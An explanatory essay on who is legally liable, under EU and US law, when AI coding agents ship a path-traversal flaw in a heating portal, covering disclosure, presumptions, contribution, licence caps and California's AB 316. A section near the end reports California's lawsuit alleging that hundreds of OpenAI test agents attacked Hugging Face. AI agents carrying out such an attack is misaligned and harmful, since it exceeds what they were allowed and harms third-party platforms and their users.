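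The customer can't see the company's logs, so Article 9 requires the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the customer has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. A court can also order the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a great deal for a trace containing hundreds of tool calls. The court must keep the request proportionate and may protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who can read an agent's prompts.

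These disclosure rules bind only the parties to the case, so a customer who sues the company alone would depend on national law to get the reviewer's prompts from its supplier.

The court must also presume some facts, unless the company disproves them:

| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
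| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

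The last row covers complex technology, and the directive gives machine learning as an example. A customer doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. In the heating case, the customer would hardly need this help, because one request containing `../` shows the defect, whatever the agents were doing when they wrote the code. The presumption would be more useful if nobody could reproduce the failure.

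The company might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company or its agents knew. Path traversal has been in public lists of weaknesses for years, so the argument would fail. It might succeed if the defect exposed the software to a kind of attack that no one had yet discovered. Member states may restrict or remove the defence.

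Customers have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A company that deletes its traces after six months could therefore face a claim nine years later with no evidence about its suppliers.

### Paying the customer and recovering the money

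If several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them under joint and several liability. This protects a customer with €30,000 of damage if the tool maker has gone bankrupt or blames the model developer. A company can't limit this liability in its terms of service, and national law can't cap it.

A company that has paid compensation can seek a contribution from any other company liable under the directive. National law determines the shares, and the directive doesn't require Shapley values or any other formula. German product liability law has traditionally considered all the circumstances, especially which party mainly caused the damage, so a finding about the planner or coder could affect how much each company pays there.

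Contracts can reduce what the company recovers. Suppose a court would make the coder's supplier bear a third of a €60,000 payment, but the supplier's contract caps claims at €12,000. If national law upholds the cap, the company recovers €12,000 instead of €20,000 and bears the other €48,000. The directive's ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek any contribution from a small software firm whose component it uses, though the firm remains fully liable to the customer.

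If a coding agent is neither a component nor a defective product, its supplier isn't liable and owes no contribution under the directive. The company could then recover from the supplier only through its contract or ordinary national law.

### Late national laws

An EU directive normally takes effect through national legislation. Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is late. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

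Until Austria adopts the directive's rules, an injured Austrian customer generally can't enforce them directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the customer might have a claim against the state for adopting the rules late. The law that applies to a portal released in Vienna in mid-December could therefore be uncertain, even though the directive's text is clear.

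### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The directive lets people claim compensation after harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, requires manufacturers to make connected products secure and keep them secure. Its main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027. It covers software that customers install, devices that connect to a network, and the online services those devices need. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary website, but it would cover the portal if the company also sold the heating controllers and they depended on the portal.

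The manufacturer will have to assess the product's security risks and check that third-party components, including any open-source library a coding agent adds, don't compromise its security. The company's own pipeline produced the unsafe download function, so it isn't a third-party component, but the general security requirements still apply to it. After release, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It also has to list the product's main software components and keep the technical documentation for at least ten years.

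The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists three deadlines for a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting: an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due within a month.

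If the company discovered the heating attack at nine o'clock on a Monday, the warning would be due by nine on Tuesday. Nobody could finish 240 replays of the pipeline by then, but the report has to describe the vulnerability, not name the agent that caused it.

The act doesn't provide compensation for customers. But breaking a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume that a product is defective under the product liability directive, so a company that skips its component checks may also find it harder to defend a claim.

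### Why the AI Act requires few logs from coding agents

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep those logs for at least six months. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, but the listed purposes don't include writing software for a customer portal.

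An agent doesn't become high-risk just because its mistakes could be expensive. If a pipeline built an AI hiring system, that system could be high-risk and need its own logs, but the logs would record how it assessed applicants, not how the agents wrote it.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an amending package, the AI omnibus, has since delayed a core part of the act. The logging duty is therefore probably not yet in force, even for the systems it covers.

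A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped people whose losses product liability law excludes. It would have required courts, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. It would also have let courts order the disclosure of information about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

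Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026. Stanciuc quotes the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. Kokalari is right that the AI Act imposes many duties, but it gives an injured customer no general right to compensation.

### Negligence in the United States

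The United States has no equivalent of the new EU directive, and the rules differ between states. A customer harmed by the portal would probably start with negligence. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage the law compensates. In California, the duty comes from a general rule, which the California Legislature summarises as making everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.

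A well-known formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a drifting barge, helps to explain what reasonable care means. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

```
B < P × L
```

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a path-traversal test for the download function costs $500, the chance of a break-in that it would prevent is 1%, and the loss would be $400,000. The expected loss is $4,000, so leaving out the test looks negligent. Courts rarely have such exact numbers and usually ask what a reasonably careful company would have done. The calculation still suggests why missing a common flaw in code that opens files is harder to excuse than missing an obscure one elsewhere.

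The important evidence is the company's choices, which include the reviewer's instructions, the missing attack test, and the time allowed for approval. The customer doesn't have to show that an AI agent was negligent, which would make little sense because an agent can't owe a duty. A trace might help the customer show that the company repeatedly saw such flaws and left the instructions unchanged.

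The suppliers are harder to hold liable this way. The case would be stronger against a tool maker that advertised that its reviewer could find security flaws, knowing it missed most of them, than against one that told customers to do their own security checks. The model developer is even harder to hold liable, because at least two other companies decided how to use its model before the code reached anybody.

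### Is software a product in American law?

A product liability claim could avoid some of these difficulties, since it can succeed even against a careful manufacturer. But American courts developed the rules for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or as information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book weren't a product, though it suggested in passing that software that failed to work as intended might be one.

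More recently, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot company. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling was a preliminary decision about a chatbot and didn't settle whether software in general is a product.

Other plaintiffs are combining several legal theories. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, one alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance. Those claims concern a product aimed at the public, but a person injured through the portal would first have to explain why the maker of a professional coding tool owed them any duty.

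### Financial losses and licence terms

Most of the damage from the portal would be financial. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally don't let a person use negligence or product liability law to recover purely financial losses caused by a product that failed to work properly, so the person has to rely on a contract. Exceptions vary by state, and courts have disagreed about how the rule applies to data breaches.

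The customer who fell ill and the one with the ruined floor could get past the rule, because one was injured and the other lost property. Customers whose files leaked might not, if they had only paid for credit monitoring. California's privacy law gives them another route for some kinds of sensitive data. They can recover roughly $100 to $800 each per incident, without proving an actual loss, if the breach resulted from a business's failure to maintain reasonable security.

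The rule matters most between the company and its suppliers. The company would usually have to claim its losses, including repairs, customer notices, legal fees and lost business, under its contract with the tool maker. But software licences commonly provide the tool "as is", exclude implied promises about quality, and cap any payment at the fees for a set period.

*M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000) shows how much such a term can limit a vendor's liability. Mortenson, a construction company, used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug, but the Supreme Court of Washington enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's claim to the price of the software.

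If the portal's owner pays $24,000 a year for its coding agent under a similar cap and loses $2 million in the break-in, it could recover at most 1.2% of its loss. Proving that the coder caused everything wouldn't raise the cap. The owner might avoid the cap by proving fraud or a breach of a separate security promise, depending on the contract and state law. Customers who never accepted the licence aren't bound by it.

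### California bars the "AI did it" defence

California's AB 316 bars all of these defendants from defending themselves by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The portal's owner therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the coder chose the unsafe join without instruction from a person. The same rule would apply to the tool maker, the model developer and the engineer. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), an announcement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, but the bill's wording is general enough to cover coding agents.

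AB 316 doesn't make defendants liable merely for using AI. They may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the fault of any other "person or entity". The company could argue that the reviewer's supplier had hidden a serious defect, but not that the reviewer itself was to blame. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. The ban probably changes few outcomes, because courts already had little reason to accept autonomy as a complete defence, but it should keep parties from wasting time on the argument.

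Fault can still affect how much each defendant pays. In California negligence cases, each defendant can be liable for all of the plaintiff's economic losses, but for non-economic losses such as pain, only in proportion to its fault. Suppose the customer who fell ill has $20,000 in medical bills and is awarded $10,000 for pain. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the company, 20% to the tool maker and 30% to the attacker. The customer could collect $25,000 from the company, made up of the full $20,000 for medical bills and half of the $10,000 for pain.

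California courts have allowed fault to be divided between a negligent business and a criminal. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man was attacked outside a bar with poor security. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the bar, so the bar had to pay only 20% of the non-economic losses. Under the EU directive, however, the portal's owner couldn't reduce its payment to the customer by blaming whoever attacked the portal.

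### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

Two older California cases deal with injured people who can't identify the wrongdoer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but nobody could tell whose gun the pellet came from. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his, and held both liable because neither could.

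Suppose the company kept no useful logs, and agents from two suppliers had worked on the download function. A customer might argue that each supplier should have to prove that its agent didn't write the unsafe line, relying on Summers v. Tice, where two hunters had both carelessly fired toward the person who was hit. The customer would first have to show that both suppliers were negligent, not just that one of the agents made a mistake. A supplier might be negligent, for example, if it knew its agent often wrote such code and sold the agent without warning anybody.

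*Summers* also doesn't fit the portal case if the logs are complete, because they show that the planner's and the coder's mistakes were each enough to cause the flaw. Courts have dealt with that problem in cases about merging fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the railway's fire may have joined another that would have burned the property anyway. The court allowed liability if the railway's fire was a substantial factor in the damage. Under this test, the suppliers of the planner and the coder probably couldn't avoid liability by pointing to each other's mistakes. The customer would still have to prove that each supplier had been negligent.

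In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with a serious shoulder injury and sued the doctors and nurses involved, some of whom had different employers. He had been unconscious and couldn't know what had happened. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had controlled the patient's body, or the equipment that might have injured it, could be required to explain their conduct.

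The portal's customers are in a similar position because they cannot see what happened in the pipeline. The argument is strongest against the company, which chose the agents, gave them their instructions and held the logs. It is weaker against a supplier that sold one agent and had no control over the others. Later courts have been cautious about *Ybarra* because it can make people liable when they did nothing wrong. No court appears to have applied either case to AI agents from different firms.

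### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026 may help establish what courts expect of companies that run many agents. It concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents OpenAI was testing. The state alleges that the attack was one of at least 80 incidents and that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

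The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested them. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports the response of OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. He added that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office.

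One company ran all of the hundreds of agents, and the state's claims are about that company's decisions. The state doesn't try to work out which agent was most at fault. The portal's customers could take the same approach, although their case would involve a flaw in released software instead of an attack by the agents.

California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

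### The engineer who approved the release

The engineer is the easiest person to identify, but is unlikely to pay the customers. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer is the company, not an employee who approves its work. In the United States, an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. An injured person could also sue the engineer personally, but would usually prefer to sue the company, which has more money and probably insurance. California law generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs.

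The engineer's approval doesn't protect the company either, because the law treats the approval as the company's own act. If the engineer had two minutes to look at the code, that may even be evidence that the company was negligent. The engineer could still lose their job, and so become a moral crumple zone within the company even where the law doesn't hold them liable. An independent consultant who promised to do a security review is in a weaker legal position than the engineer, because the company could sue them for breaking that promise.

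### When it matters which agent erred

| Situation | Does the particular agent matter? |
|---|---|
| A customer brings a product liability claim against the company in the EU | Hardly, because the product was defective whichever agent caused it |
| A customer brings a negligence claim against the company in the US | A little, as evidence of which precaution was missing |
| A customer claims against a supplier | Yes, because the supplier's own product or conduct has to be at fault |
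| The company seeks money from a supplier | Yes, subject to the contract |
| One company trained the model, built the agents and ran them | Only for repairing the pipeline |

If the company has to prove that a supplier's agent was responsible, it needs better evidence than a language model's reading of the log. In most American civil cases, a party has to prove that its claim is more likely true than not. A method that often names the wrong step, even when the failure is visible, can hardly meet that standard by itself. Under the *Daubert* standard, federal courts also consider whether an expert's method has been tested and how often it is wrong. The company would do better to present the original artifacts, a reproducible attack and properly controlled replays, and to use the model's reading at most as a lead.

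The company is also the party most likely to have the evidence. The Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) makes whoever runs the orchestration responsible for a coherent audit trail, although it describes the broader responsibility for managing risks as shared among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The document isn't law, but a court could treat such guidance as evidence of what a careful company does. Putting the company in charge of the audit trail also makes practical sense, because it sees every handoff, while a supplier sees only its own agent's work.

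Once the company expects a lawsuit, American law requires it to preserve relevant records, so it has to stop routinely deleting old traces. If it loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If it deleted them to keep them from the other side, the court can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company.

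The company can't rely on these duties to get evidence from its suppliers, which may have deleted their logs before anyone expected a dispute. Two firms can also give conflicting accounts of the same review while the log that would settle the matter stays private, as happened with Snowflake's flaw. Each supplier's contract should state how long the supplier keeps prompts, model versions and review logs, and who may inspect them after a break-in. It should also state what each agent has to check, because a supplier that never promised a security review can reasonably deny that its reviewer failed to do one. A higher liability cap for security failures may be worth more to the company than better tracing, because it can't recover more than the contract allows, even with perfect proof.
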